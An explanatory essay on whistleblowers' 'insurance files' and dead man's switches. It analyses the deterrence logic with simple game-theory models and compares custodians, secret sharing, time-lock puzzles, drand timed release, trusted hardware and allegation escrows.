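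Official advice supports his view. Germany's information security office recommends AES with keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits for new systems. According to NIST guidance that Valsorda quotes, AES-256 should remain safe "for a very long time" even if quantum computers turn out much cheaper than expected, provided nobody finds a new weakness in AES itself.

Researchers keep looking for weaknesses in ciphers, now with the help of AI. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on a seven-round version of AES-128 that its model Claude Mythos Preview made 200 to 800 times faster. The full cipher scrambles data in ten rounds. The attack also requires about 2¹⁰⁵ texts chosen by the attacker and encrypted with the secret key. Someone who has only downloaded a sealed archive can't get any, so they can't use the attack to open it. But the same model took about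 60 hours to find a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review, and a similar discovery can end a cipher's useful life with little warning.

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet". They said that these weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed, but that the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, the newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers. The companies are withholding their methods and did not name any cipher, so their statement gives no grounds for concluding that AES or any other particular cipher is broken.

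Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had urged the operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum methods. According to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, officials did not say that anyone had broken current encryption, but the agency's advisory stressed that being able to replace a cipher matters as much as its strength. A bank can replace the encryption on its website, but nobody can do that for an archive that thousands of strangers have downloaded. Sabin (2026) reports in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that the agency also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to unlock later. They can download a public insurance file without having to intercept it.

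Strong encryption also won't protect an archive if its key was sent under weaker encryption. Encryption programs commonly lock a file with AES and then lock the AES key with the recipient's public key. Someone who records both can wait until the public-key method is broken, then recover the AES key and open the file without attacking AES. The key Assange wrote on a scrap of paper was not exposed to this attack.

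## When does a threat to publish deter retaliation?

Even a secure archive protects its owner only if it changes what the other side decides to do. Thomas Schelling, an American economist who worked out much of the theory of nuclear deterrence, points out in *The Art of Commitment* that "One more step and I shoot" works only with an unspoken assurance that the speaker won't shoot if the other person stops. He had seen that assurance fail at home, when he was trying to control one of his children with a vague threat of anger and another child remarked, "Daddy's mad already." *The Diplomacy of Violence* adds that the prospect of certain death may stun a person but gives them no choice.

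A reporter who relies on an insurance file therefore has to persuade the target, the organisation or government that might retaliate, that retaliation will release the payload and that restraint will keep it secret. Reporters tend to work hard on the threat and neglect the assurance. The game theorist Roger Myerson (2018) combines the two in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, where the value of a threat is proportional to the chance of punishment after a provocation minus the chance without one.

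### A simple model

Let *G* be what retaliation is worth to the target and *L* what release would cost it. Release follows retaliation with probability *q*, and happens anyway with probability *r*. If the target retaliates, it expects to end up with *G* − *qL*. If it holds back, it expects to lose *rL*. Holding back is the better choice when

(*q* − *r*)*L* > *G*.

Suppose the target would gain *G* = 10 by retaliating and lose *L* = 100 if the material were published. It puts the chance of publication at *q* = 0.20 if it retaliates and *r* if it doesn't. If *r* is 0.05, retaliation adds 15 to the target's expected loss, which is more than the gain of 10, so the target holds back. If *r* is 0.12, retaliation adds only 8, so the target retaliates. The threat is equally strong in both cases, but it fails in the second because the target thinks publication is more likely even if it doesn't retaliate.

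These probabilities are the target's beliefs, which may be wrong. Schelling illustrates this with a character from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent* who walks around London with explosives in his jacket and a detonator in his hand. The character explains that the police leave him alone because they believe he would use the bomb, and that the bomb by itself gives him no protection.

Greenwald first described Snowden's arrangement as a way to make sure the stories came out, which would put *r* close to 1. His July column, which Common Dreams republished, fits the model better. In it he argued that an attack on Snowden could lead to the release of far more than journalists would publish after vetting the documents. *L* is then only the extra damage from an unvetted release, and *r* is the chance of such a release without an attack.

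The other quantities change too. Commenters on Schneier's post about the switch suggested that the National Security Agency would already be repairing whatever Snowden could expose, and would become more likely to find his custodians over time. Repairs lower *L*, and finding custodians lowers *q*. If *L* falls from 100 to 60 in the example, the extra loss drops from 15 to 9 and the threat no longer deters retaliation. Other commenters thought the government mainly wanted to make an example of Snowden. A threat to publish doesn't reduce that motive, and if the motive raises *G* from 10 to 20, the target retaliates even when *r* is 0.05.

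The model also assumes that the target is one person who weighs losses calmly. In a company, the manager who wants a reporter gone may bear little of the loss if documents come out, and may not even know about the threat. Suppose the manager gains 10 from the dismissal and bears a tenth of the company's loss. The manager's expected extra loss is then only 1.5, less than the gain, although the company's is 15. To deter the dismissal, the reporter has to reach someone who would bear the loss and can overrule the manager.

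Deterrence depends on the target acting in its own interest, but governments can act out of anger. Greenwald's column accused the US government of "wild irrationality" for trapping Snowden in Russia. If he was right, that was a reason to expect less from a threat to publish.

### Outsiders who want the documents

Schneier objects that a switch gives people who want the documents out a reason to kill their owner, and the model also shows why this problem is hard to avoid. Suppose release is worth *W* to an outsider, and the expense and risk of attacking the reporter amount to *C*. The outsider gains from an attack if (*q* − *r*)*W* > *C*, so the same gap between *q* and *r* that deters the target also gives the outsider a reason to attack. An arrangement can deter the target without tempting the outsider only if the gap is larger than *G*/*L* and smaller than *C*/*W*. With the earlier numbers,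 the gap has to exceed 0.10. If *C* is 10 and *W* is 50, any gap between 0.10 and 0.20 meets both conditions. If *W* is 200, the gap has to stay below 0.05, so no arrangement meets both.

The risk that outsiders would kill Snowden to trigger publication depends on who they are. Techdirt's *Snowden's 'Dead Man's Switch' May Just Make Him A Bigger Target* discussed people who wanted to hurt the United States or simply cause chaos, and suggested that individuals were more likely to try this than rival states. Several of Schneier's readers agreed that states were less likely to do so, because a foreign intelligence service would rather read the files privately than see them published, and couldn't be sure that they contained nothing embarrassing to itself. One reader added that anyone able to kill Snowden could probably force him to release the files instead. That would be true only if Snowden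 still had access to them, which he denied.

Greenwald had touched on the problem a few days before Schneier's post, telling the Associated Press that the arrangement was meant to protect Snowden from "extremely rogue behavior on the part of the United States", as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor. If the custodians would release the files only after an American attack, nobody else would gain by killing Snowden, but the custodians would have to find out who was responsible. Techdirt predicted that everyone would blame the US government whoever had done it, and that nobody would believe its denial. An outsider who wanted the files released could count on the custodians to wrongly blame the US government too.

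Greenwald replied to the charge of blackmail: "That's not a threat. Those are facts." Schelling's (1980) distinction between threats and warnings in *The Strategy of Conflict* gives this reply some support. A threat commits the speaker to do something they would clearly prefer not to do when the time comes, while a warning only tells the other side what is going to happen. If Snowden had already set up a switch, he had made the commitment, and Greenwald, who had no control over it, was passing on a warning. Whether the distinction matters in court depends on extortion law. It doesn't answer Schneier's objection, because outsiders could read the warning too.

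The best reply came from Schneier's readers. The first to comment argued that the switch would give the US government a reason to protect Snowden from everybody else. *Thoughts on Snowden's Dead Man's Switch*, a post on a law blog, quotes another reader who added that the government would also have a stronger reason to capture him before someone else got to him. American protection would probably have meant imprisonment for Snowden. The post still defends him against the charge of irrationality, because the United States had by then killed some of its own citizens abroad without trial.

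Keeping the switch secret avoids attracting outsiders, but a secret switch, like an unlisted SafeBox deposit, deters nobody. The reporter could compromise by telling only the target, but can't stop the target's staff from talking, and nobody else can see whether each side keeps its word. Myerson argues that promises and threats are most believable when independent observers can publicly judge whether people have kept them.

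### Can anyone prove that a switch exists?

A reporter could also bluff, so the target will want to know whether a switch exists. Cryptographers argued about this on a mailing list in the summer of 2013, after Greenwald's first remarks. The pseudonymous contributor StealthMonger (2013), in *Snowden "fabricated digital keys" to get access*, described an idea from an earlier discussion. A program with published source code would hold a secret and release it if its owner stopped sending regular, digitally signed messages. Anybody could read the code to confirm that it would do so.

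James A. Donald had already pointed out that an opponent could defeat the scheme by disconnecting the machine from the internet. StealthMonger suggested putting the program on a public web server too widely used for anyone to cut off, but conceded that its safety would then depend on the server rather than on cryptography.

Rich Salz proposed a simpler arrangement, in which a lawyer would disclose the decryption key if anything happened to Snowden. StealthMonger (2013), in *dead man switch*, replied that an opponent can check a program but can't check a lawyer's instructions without knowing who the lawyer is, and could then interfere with the lawyer. Still, the agency could not safely assume that the lawyer was a bluff.

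Jerry Leichter (2013), replying in *dead man switch*, called the choice between a lawyer and an automated switch a false dichotomy. He argued that a physical machine would be even easier to interfere with than a lawyer. Published code shows only that a switch could be running in one or more places, just as one lawyer with instructions shows that there could be others. In either case, he wrote, the hard part is keeping something physical working while an opponent is looking for it.

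Leichter seems to have had the stronger argument. A reporter can prove that a kind of switch is possible, but usually can't prove that a particular one exists without showing the target where to find it. Schelling had noticed the same dilemma in military threats, where evidence that a weapon works may help the enemy defend against it.

StealthMonger's remark about bluffs is only sometimes true. Suppose the target thinks there is a 25% chance that the switch is real, and that a real one would work 80% of the time. Then *q* is 0.25 × 0.80, or 0.20, as in the first example. With *r* at 0.05, that is enough to deter a target with 100 to lose and 10 to gain. If the target had only 50 to lose, the extra expected loss would be 7.5, which is less than the gain of 10, so the threat would not deter it.

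### When release would harm the public

The analysis so far assumes that the reporter is willing to see the payload published. This is usually true when the payload is evidence of fraud, so the reporter's statement is closer to a warning than a threat and needs little proof of resolve. The weak point is *r*, because the target may wonder why someone so keen to publish would keep quiet in return for being left alone.

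If someone who reports a danger at an AI developer threatens to release model weights or a working attack method in response to retaliation, the developer has little reason to believe the threat. A person who risked a career to prevent harm would have to cause that harm in revenge for losing the career. The developer can trust the person's assurance that the material will stay private if there is no retaliation, because the person plainly doesn't want it released.

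Snowden's reported switch had some of this weakness. Greenwald wrote that Snowden had all sorts of documents that could quickly and seriously harm the United States, but had published none of them. This was a good defence of Snowden's motives, but it also gave the government the same reason Gellman had to doubt the switch.

Schelling describes several ways to make a threat believable when the person making it would rather not carry it out, but all of them have serious drawbacks for whistleblowers and reporters. One is to remove one's own choice, as a general does by burning the bridge behind his army. For a reporter, this means an automatic switch that nobody can overrule. It would restore the target's belief in the threat, but nobody could stop publication after learning that the reporter was in hospital and had not been murdered.

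Schelling compares the risk of accidental release to a watchdog that bites innocent passers-by as well as burglars. Suppose an automatic switch works 95% of the time after retaliation and has a 2% chance each year of going off by mistake. Over five years, the chance of a mistake is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. With the earlier values of *G* and *L*, retaliating adds about 85 to the target's expected loss for a gain of 10, so deterrence looks strong. If there is also a one-in-ten chance that the target retaliates anyway, through anger, confusion or a manager acting alone, the overall chance of release is about 18%. Roughly 9% comes from mistakes while the target holds back, and 9.5% from retaliation. If the payload is a set of model weights, the public bears this risk, which the inequality does not include.

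A whistleblower can also make the threat more convincing by handing the decision to publish to someone with fewer scruples. Schelling's example is giving sadists the authority to punish. But if the file contains an attack method, a custodian who would readily publish it should not be trusted with it.

The reporter could instead leave the outcome partly to chance. Schelling argued that a state can credibly threaten a *risk* of nuclear war even when it would never choose one, because a crisis can escalate beyond its control. Similarly, a reporter could truthfully say that several friends hold the payload and that nobody can be sure what they will do if the developer ruins the reporter. The developer may well believe this because the danger is real, and that danger is mostly to other people.

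Schelling also showed that a threat need only be large enough to deter. In the model, a gap between *q* and *r* just above *G*/*L* is enough. If the developer would lose 1,000 from release and gain 10 from retaliation, the gap need only be slightly more than one percentage point, and a more reliable switch only adds to the public's risk. But even a 1% chance of releasing something catastrophic may be far too much. Schelling noted that making a punishment less likely reduces both sides' expected losses in the same proportion, whereas making the punishment itself smaller may not. A reporter can therefore threaten to publish something less dangerous that would still hurt the developer. For example, proof that managers ignored a written warning could do the developer serious harm without helping an attacker, so the reporter would be willing to publish it.

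A dangerous payload also makes Schneier's problem worse. The outsiders who would gain most from the release of an attack method are people who would use it. They may value it far more than anyone valued a bulk release of Snowden's files, while the developer may lose no more than before.

### Which retaliation counts?

Killing is the easiest form of retaliation to define as a trigger for publication, because it happens all at once and leaves a record. People may still dispute the cause, as they did after Silkwood's crash, but the custodians will know that the reporter is dead. Most employees who report a danger, however, have more reason to fear losing their jobs than being killed.

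| Retaliation | When it happens | How the target may explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Killing | At one moment | An accident, a suicide or somebody else's crime |
| Arrest | At one moment, usually on record | An unrelated offence |
| Dismissal | On one date, often after months of pressure | Job cuts, poor work or a breach of security rules |
| Lawsuit | Over months or years | An ordinary claim to enforce a contract |
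| Blacklisting | On no particular date, and often unseen | Other applicants were better |

Even in Snowden's case, it was unclear what would trigger publication. Techdirt noted that nobody had explained whether an arrest or a successful extradition would set off the switch. Philipp Gühring (2013), in *dead man switch*, suggested to a mailing list that trusted people should hold shares of the key and act when they "believe you are dead or imprisoned". This sensibly relies on the custodians' judgement, but it does nothing for someone who has lost a job.

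A target can exploit a vague boundary by moving slowly. Schelling illustrates these "salami tactics" with a child who has been told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with bare feet submerged, then stands up, then wades a little deeper, and the parent never sees a clear act of disobedience. Schelling also observes that landlords seldom evict tenants by force, since turning off the water and electricity works as well and provokes less.

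A developer can get around a threat to publish by retaliating in small steps, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that getting rid of a reporter is worth 15 to the developer, that release would mean a loss of 100, and that an abrupt dismissal would raise the chance of release by 20 percentage points. The expected loss of 20 exceeds the gain, so the developer doesn't dismiss the reporter. It can instead take five steps worth 3 each: leaving the reporter out of meetings, writing a bad review, moving the reporter to a dull project, restricting access and finally not renewing the contract. No custodian wants to publish secrets over a bad review, so each step might add only 2 points to the chance of release, for an expected loss of 2. Each step is therefore worth taking, and all five together remove the reporter at an expected gain of 5.

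A stricter trigger can still misfire. Under a rule of "release on dismissal", the payload comes out if the company closes the whole department, but stays sealed if the company retaliates by letting a contract lapse. Myerson warns that no finite set of words will capture exactly what a threatener means, and that an opponent may find a way to satisfy the words and still do the harm. He recommends stating general principles and letting sympathetic but independent observers interpret them. For a reporter, that means giving custodians some discretion. They would be harder to outmanoeuvre than a program, but they would also be slower, and the developer would have a strong incentive to argue with them.

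Myerson also suggests matching the severity of the response to the severity of the behaviour. One of Schneier's readers similarly suggested that Snowden's friends might release a few documents if they thought someone was torturing him. A reporter could let custodians answer a demotion with a letter to the board, and a dismissal with a report to a regulator. Small responses are more believable than a single enormous one, and a letter sent by mistake does limited damage. They require a payload with parts that somebody would be willing to send, which rules out a file containing only model weights.

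Gradual retaliation also helps the developer because it has already begun by the time the reporter is sure of it, and stopping it is harder than preventing it. Schelling calls pressure to stop or reverse an action "compellence" to distinguish it from deterrence. A developer that was never going to dismiss a reporter can leave things as they are, and nobody will know whether the threat had any effect. A developer that has already dismissed the reporter would have to reinstate them by some deadline, in full view of its staff, and would look as if it had given in. It would also want assurance that the reporter wouldn't come back with another demand. Schelling remarks that ordinary blackmailers find that assurance hard to give, and a reporter who threatens to publish unless reinstated will sound much like a blackmailer.

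## How can release be tied to a condition?

No mechanism can detect retaliation directly. *Time-lock encryption*, an online survey that starts from WikiLeaks' insurance file, says it is hard to imagine how abstract mathematics could detect an assassination. A dismissal presented as job cuts would be even harder to detect. Every method therefore responds to a substitute signal, such as silence, a date or a friend's opinion that something is wrong. As a result, it may release the files when nobody has retaliated or fail to release them when somebody has.

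| Method | What causes release | What the reporter has to trust | Can the reporter cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with instructions | That person's judgement | One person's honesty and care | Yes, by asking |
| Missed check-in | Silence for a set period | The service that runs the timer | Yes, until the period ends |
| Threshold secret sharing | Agreement among *k* custodians | Fewer than *k* are dishonest or careless, and at least *k* are reachable | Only if custodians cooperate |
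| Time-lock puzzle | A long computation | A forecast of computer speeds | No, once others have it |
| Public randomness network | A date | The network's operators, and its survival | No, once others have the file |
| Trusted hardware | Whatever its program can check | The manufacturer and the program | Yes, if the program allows it |

### People and check-ins

The simplest method is to give a lawyer or friend the key and instructions on when to release it. This keeper can check on the whistleblower, for example by calling a hospital, before doing anything irreversible, but may also lose the key, leak it or refuse to pass it on. Tim May, who raised the problem of timed release on a mailing list in 1993, wanted to rely on legal privilege and economic incentives. That approach favours a lawyer over a friend, because a lawyer who leaked the key could lose their licence.

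A check-in system uses a timer that can detect only a missed check-in. A whistleblower who has lost their job can still log in every week, so the kind of retaliation that most employees fear would not trigger a release. A kidnapper who has the password could also log in and prevent the release.

Silence also has many innocent causes. Suppose a reporter must log in once a week and misses 1% of logins. If a single missed login triggers release, the chance of a false alarm within a year is about 41% (1 − 0.99⁵²). Waiting for three missed logins in a row cuts this to roughly 1 in 20,000, if the lapses are independent. But someone in intensive care will miss all three, and the longer wait gives an attacker three weeks to find the machine.

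Even a timer with a long delay will mostly produce false alarms if attacks are rare. If the reporter has a 1% chance each year of a long silence for harmless reasons and a 0.1% chance of one caused by an attack, ten of every eleven releases will be mistakes.

It is safer for a missed check-in to alert the custodians than to publish anything. They can then look for the reporter, who can cancel the release if all is well. But an attacker can force the reporter to cancel. Custodians can reduce that risk by insisting on meeting the reporter before they accept a cancellation, though a frightened reporter may still lie to them.

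### How a key can be split

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts from a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock documents in a cabinet that opens only when at least six are present. With ordinary padlocks, every group of five needs a lock that none of them can open but each of the other six can. That requires 462 locks, one for each possible group of five, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys, whereas Shamir's method gives each person one number.

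A small example uses the secret 7 and arithmetic modulo 13, in which only the remainder after division by 13 counts. The reporter wants any two of three custodians to be able to recover the secret, so the reporter picks a random slope, here 3, and draws the line

*f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x* (mod 13).

The first custodian receives *f*(1) = 10. The second receives *f*(2), which is 13 and so becomes 0, and the third receives *f*(3), which is 16 and becomes 3.

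Suppose the first and third custodians meet. Between *x* = 1 and *x* = 3 the value goes from 10 to 3, a change of −7, or 6 modulo 13. That change took two steps, so the slope is 3. Subtracting the slope from the value at *x* = 1 gives *f*(0) = 10 − 3 = 7, the secret.

The first custodian, acting alone, knows only that the line passes through 10 at *x* = 1. If the secret were 4, the slope would be 6, and if the secret were 5, the slope would be 5. Each of the thirteen possible secrets matches exactly one slope, and the reporter chose the slope at random, so all thirteen remain equally likely. The same argument holds for a real key, which needs a much larger prime than 13.

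Shamir recommends *n* = 2*k* − 1, which for a threshold of three means five custodians. Any three of them can open the archive or, by refusing, block its release. An important custodian can hold more than one share. With the same threshold, a lawyer holding two shares could open the archive with one friend, but it would take three friends to open it without the lawyer.

The basic scheme cannot detect a false share. If the third custodian handed in 5 instead of 3, the calculation would give 6 with no sign that anything was wrong. *Shamir Secret Sharing*, an online explainer, lists extensions that let custodians check that their shares are consistent.

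### Two groups of friends

One person who reports a conflict with an AI developer chose something simpler. In *How to Stay Healthy and Well*, a guide on the EA Forum (a discussion site for the effective altruism movement), this person says that the developer's leader made a veiled threat, warning that other people might do unpredictable things out of love for the company. This is the person's own account, and the guide names neither the leader nor the company.

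One guide describes how its author gave an encrypted archive to some friends and the password to others, so that release requires one person from each group. The guide calls this a dead man's switch but describes no regular signal, so release depends on the friends judging that something has happened. It also advises giving a law firm a complete, unencrypted copy.

The guide advises owners of such a switch to disclose that it exists but not whom it targets or what it contains, because the target's enemies might otherwise attack the owner to force a release. This partly answers Schneier's objection to Snowden's switch. But the guide also says that its author's dispute is with a frontier AI lab, and there are few of those, so an outsider would have few possible targets to consider.

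The claim that the system has "no single point of failure" is true of release. But five people hold the archive and five hold the password, so any one of 25 pairs could break its secrecy by opening it.

Suppose each holder has a 10% chance of letting their part fall into the wrong hands, independently of the others. The friends' archive opens wrongly if this happens to at least one person in each group, which has a probability of (1 − 0.9⁵)², or about 17%. In a 3-of-5 split where all five custodians also keep a copy of the archive, at least three would have to let their parts fall into the wrong hands, which has a probability of about 0.9%.

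The friends' scheme does better when release is justified. If each holder is reachable with probability 0.9, it fails only when everyone in one of the groups is out of reach, so it succeeds (1 − 0.1⁵)², or about 99.998%, of the time. The 3-of-5 split succeeds about 99.1% of the time. Changing the threshold moves both figures:

| Arrangement | Chance of opening wrongly | Chance of opening when needed |
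|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of 5 | 41% | 99.999% |
| Any 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 99.95% |
| Any 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| Any 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 91.9% |
| All 5 | 0.001% | 59% |
| One from each of two groups of 5 | 17% | 99.998% |

The reporter might accept a 17% chance of early release in return for near certainty of publication if the archive holds a memo showing that managers ignored a warning. Accepting that chance would be reckless if the archive held a working attack method, and even a 0.9% chance may be too high.

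The guide also warns against elaborate and brittle encryption schemes, and a failed election run by cryptographers offers some support for that warning. The International Association for Cryptologic Research, an academic body, split the key to its 2025 election among three trustees and needed all three to count the votes. One trustee lost his part, and the association had to annul the result, as Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* describes. According to heise online's *WTF*, the cryptographers had considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out.

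Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results* reports that the association will now require only two of the three keys. With the 90% figure used above, that raises the chance of a successful count from 73% to 97%, but it also raises the chance that enough keys fall into the wrong hands from 0.1% to 2.8%. The association could hold its election again, but nobody can repeat a reporter's deposit after the reporter has died.

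### Why custodians fail together

All these figures assume that custodians fail independently. But custodians often know one another because they are friends of the same person. They may use the same messaging app or work for the same employer, and one lawsuit can reach all of them. The guide's author found most of the holders at events, which suggests that many move in the same circles.

Suppose each holder's risk stays at 10%, but half of it comes from a single event that would expose everyone, such as a flaw in an app they all use. The chance that a 3-of-5 archive opens wrongly then rises from 0.9% to about 5%. The chance for the two groups of friends falls from 17% to about 10%, because failures now tend to happen together. The threshold scheme is still safer, but its risk is now about half that of the two groups, instead of about a twentieth.

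Shared software can also stop a release. Several organisations jointly run drand, a program that produces public random numbers and works only if enough of them take part. drand's *testnet ceremony post mortem* (2024) describes how connections between machines on a test network began to fail after their operators installed an update. The network fell below the number of participants it needed, even though the operators were separate organisations. Custodians in different countries are less independent than they might expect if they all run the same program.

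Refreshing the shares helps against a thief who collects them slowly, because the thief has to get enough shares between one refresh and the next. In the earlier example, the reporter could tell the three custodians to add 2, 4 and 6 to their shares, which would become 12, 4 and 9 modulo 13. The new shares lie on the line 7 + 5*x*, so any two of them still give 7. But a thief who stole the first custodian's old share, 10, and later steals the third custodian's new one, 9, calculates 4 instead of 7.

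This protection works only if the custodians destroy their old shares, because any two old shares can still be combined to give 7. Shamir notes that a departing executive's share counts as destroyed only when even the executive can no longer access it. Refreshing the shares also doesn't help once somebody has reconstructed the key.

The two groups of friends can't do anything similar. If the author falls out with someone who knows the password, the author has to recover every copy of the archive to change it, and a friend could have kept an extra copy.

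### Locking a file until a date

A reporter who doesn't want to trust custodians can lock the payload for a fixed time instead. *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto* (Rivest, Shamir and Wagner, 1996) proposed a puzzle that takes a predictable amount of computing to solve. The solver repeatedly squares a number, each time keeping only the remainder after division by *n*, the product of two secret primes. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so using a thousand computers instead of one saves little time.

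The puzzle's creator can take a shortcut by using the primes. Suppose *n* is 33, or 3 × 11, and the puzzle is to square 2 ten times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 33 each time. The solver gets 4, 16, 25, 31, 4, 16, 25, 31, 4 and finally 16. Ten squarings amount to raising 2 to the power 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The creator multiplies 3 − 1 by 11 − 1 to get 20, divides 1,024 by 20 to leave a remainder of 4, and calculates 2⁴ = 16 directly. If the file's key is 7, the creator adds 16 and publishes 23. The solver has to do all ten squarings to learn what to subtract. A real puzzle uses trillions of squarings, and primes so large that nobody can recover them from *n*.

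A time-lock puzzle takes a set amount of computing to solve, which corresponds only roughly to a set amount of time. The delay also begins only when someone starts solving the puzzle. Rivest and colleagues point out that if someone waits five years before starting on a ten-year puzzle, the answer will arrive about fifteen years after the puzzle was created. They thought the method was best suited to delays of less than a month.

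Longer forecasts have gone wrong. In 1999 Rivest published a puzzle of about 80 trillion squarings, which he expected to take 35 years to solve. MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* reports that Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, solved it 15 years early, after three and a half years of computing. *Time-lock encryption* reports that a second team needed only two months, using chips it had configured for the task. Those chips were 21 times faster than Fabrot's ordinary processor, so an opponent who had them could open in about five weeks a file meant to stay shut for two years on a machine like his. Each squaring took much less time than Rivest had predicted, though nobody had found a way to avoid doing them.

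Once other people have a puzzle, the reporter can't stop it from opening. It will open on schedule even if the developer treats the reporter well, so it gives the developer no reason to refrain from retaliating. *Time-lock encryption* describes a case where cancelling does work. A bitcoin owner gives a friend a time-locked copy of the key that controls the coins. As long as the owner is alive and free, they can move the coins before the lock opens, which makes the friend's copy worthless. A reporter can't make a document worthless in this way. The closest equivalent is a document describing an attack that becomes harmless once the developer fixes the flaw, but nobody can fix model weights that strangers already have.

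A reporter could try to turn the puzzle into a dead-man switch by giving a custodian a new one every month, with a later opening date, and asking the custodian to delete the old one. If the reporter disappeared, the last puzzle would open. But a custodian who secretly kept an earlier puzzle could solve it while the reporter was still safe, so the reporter still has to trust the custodian.

### Timed release by a public network

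Rivest and colleagues also suggested having agents publish, at regular intervals, a fresh secret that anyone could use as a key. The League of Entropy, a group of companies, universities and foundations that runs drand, now provides something similar. Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler's *tlock* describes drand as a network of 23 machines. Each machine holds a share of a signing key that has never existed in one place, and at fixed intervals at least 13 of them jointly sign the current round number.

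Anyone can work out which round will fall at noon on a future date and lock a file so that the signature on that round's number will open it, without telling the network that the file exists. When the date arrives, the network publishes the signature as usual, and everyone with the file can read it. After that, as Gailly and colleagues note, even the person who locked the file can't prevent anyone from opening it. Someone who wants only a regulator to read the file can encrypt it with the regulator's public key before adding the time lock.

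This method times the release much more accurately than a puzzle, but the reporter has to trust the operators. Thirteen of the 23 could conspire to sign a future round early, and if eleven dropped out, the remaining twelve could not sign at all. The network also has to keep running until the chosen date. League of Entropy's *DRAND network status* showed the main network running without interruption for 90 days in 2026. Karma's *Q1 Resharing ceremony and maintenance* lists quarterly maintenance milestones only to the end of that year, so somebody who wants to lock a file until 2035 would need the network to last years beyond them.

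One such network, fastnet, has already closed. drand (2023) used it to launch timed encryption on its main service. The operators soon found that fastnet's signatures didn't comply with a forthcoming technical standard, and the League voted to shut it down. Randamu's *fastnet to be sunset long live quicknet* explains that the operators couldn't contact fastnet's users because they didn't know who they were. They announced the change publicly, and drand's *fastnet sunsetting dates are set* gave everyone until 31 October to move. A file locked to a date after the shutdown would stay locked unless enough operators had kept their shares and agreed to sign for it.

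Timed encryption could also fail by letting someone open a file early. Factoring a puzzle's *n* lets anyone take the creator's shortcut. If someone could calculate the network's signing key from its public key, they could immediately open every file locked to a future date. Gailly and colleagues acknowledge that a quantum computer could make that calculation.

The danger may be closer than that. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the agency's wording on 2 December that the most common 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He thought RSA, which like the puzzles relies on the difficulty of factoring, might do as a stopgap. The League uses another elliptic curve, BLS12-381, which is not on his list. His inference therefore doesn't show that the League's time locks are broken, but it is a good reason not to use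 them for anything that must stay secret for years. Shamir's scheme doesn't have this weakness, because it relies on neither factoring nor elliptic curves.

Gailly and colleagues suggest extending the method so that a network signs a statement when some other condition is met. Their example combines a date with the number of tokens in a financial pool, both of which a computer can check. A computer couldn't check whether a developer had forced somebody out, so a person would have to tell the network, and the release would again depend on that person's judgement and honesty.

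### Trusted hardware

A tamper-resistant device can hold a key and release it only when its program's conditions are met. Rivest and colleagues thought their publishing agents were simple enough to build into one. Intel's SGX, a protected area inside some processors, is meant to keep a program's secrets even from the owner of the machine. A program running there could wait for signed check-ins and release the key if they stopped.

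Unlike a time-locked file in strangers' hands, a hardware device that holds the only copy of the key lets the reporter cancel the release. Once the device erases the key on the reporter's order, every copy of the archive stays unreadable for as long as the cipher remains unbroken. But the reporter has to trust the manufacturer. *Time-lock encryption* rejects Intel's SGX because researchers had been finding security problems in it since well before Spectre, a family of processor flaws.

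Even a perfect device depends on the signals it receives. An outsider who wants the file published can block the reporter's check-ins, so that the device responds as if the reporter had died. A target who wants to keep the file from being published can disconnect the device. Storing shares of the key on several devices in different places makes both attacks harder. But if all the devices are the same model, a single flaw could give an attacker every share.

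## Do escrows that wait for a second witness make reporting safer?

An allegation escrow releases a sealed report when it receives a second report of the same wrongdoing. It therefore doesn't have to detect retaliation, and nobody has to interpret a missed check-in or guess why a contract lapsed. It also involves no threat to the organisation, which may never learn that a sealed report exists. The reporter's protection comes from not being the only accuser.

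### Why nobody wants to go first

Ayres and Unkovic observe that in sexual harassment cases, once one reluctant accuser comes forward, others often soon follow. The first accuser bears the most risk because it is one person's word against another's, the accused can attack the accuser's character, and the accuser can't know whether other victims exist or would speak up. If every victim waits for someone else to go first, a person who has harassed several people may never face a complaint. Economists call this the penguin problem, after hungry penguins on an ice floe that each wait for another to dive in first, in case there is a killer whale.

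Some victims also hesitate because they aren't sure what happened to them counts as harassment. Hearing that others objected to the same behaviour can resolve that doubt. An engineer who suspects that colleagues rigged a safety test, but may have misread the results, is in a similar position.

In the escrow that Ayres and Unkovic propose, depositors don't know whether their complaint is the first or the one that will trigger release. Because the second depositor hasn't heard the first one's story, investigators have less reason to suspect copying, so similar details in the two accounts are good evidence that both are true. Each account also dates from soon after the events.

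They think the same method could help whistleblowers. They cite, for example, the Los Angeles Police Department's former practice of "freeway therapy", transferring officers who reported misconduct to posts far from home. They don't expect an escrow to end unofficial reprisals like this, but they think matched reports would make the worst patterns of wrongdoing easier to prove.

### The costs of waiting

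An escrow can also reduce the number of complaints that anyone investigates, as Ayres and Unkovic concede. They simulated a university where some professors harass one to four students. Each victim has a 10% chance of complaining directly. Once there is an escrow, 5% of those direct complainants use it instead, and so do 15% of the victims who would have kept quiet. They got these percentages by informally asking professors and students what seemed plausible.

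If a professor has two victims and there is no escrow, the chance that at least one complains is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. With an escrow, each victim complains directly with probability 9.5% and makes a deposit with probability 14%. An investigation follows if either complains directly or both make deposits, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.905² + 0.14², or about 20%. For a professor with four victims, the escrow raises the chance from 34% to 41%. For a professor with only one, it lowers the chance from 10% to 9.5%, because a lone deposit cannot be matched.

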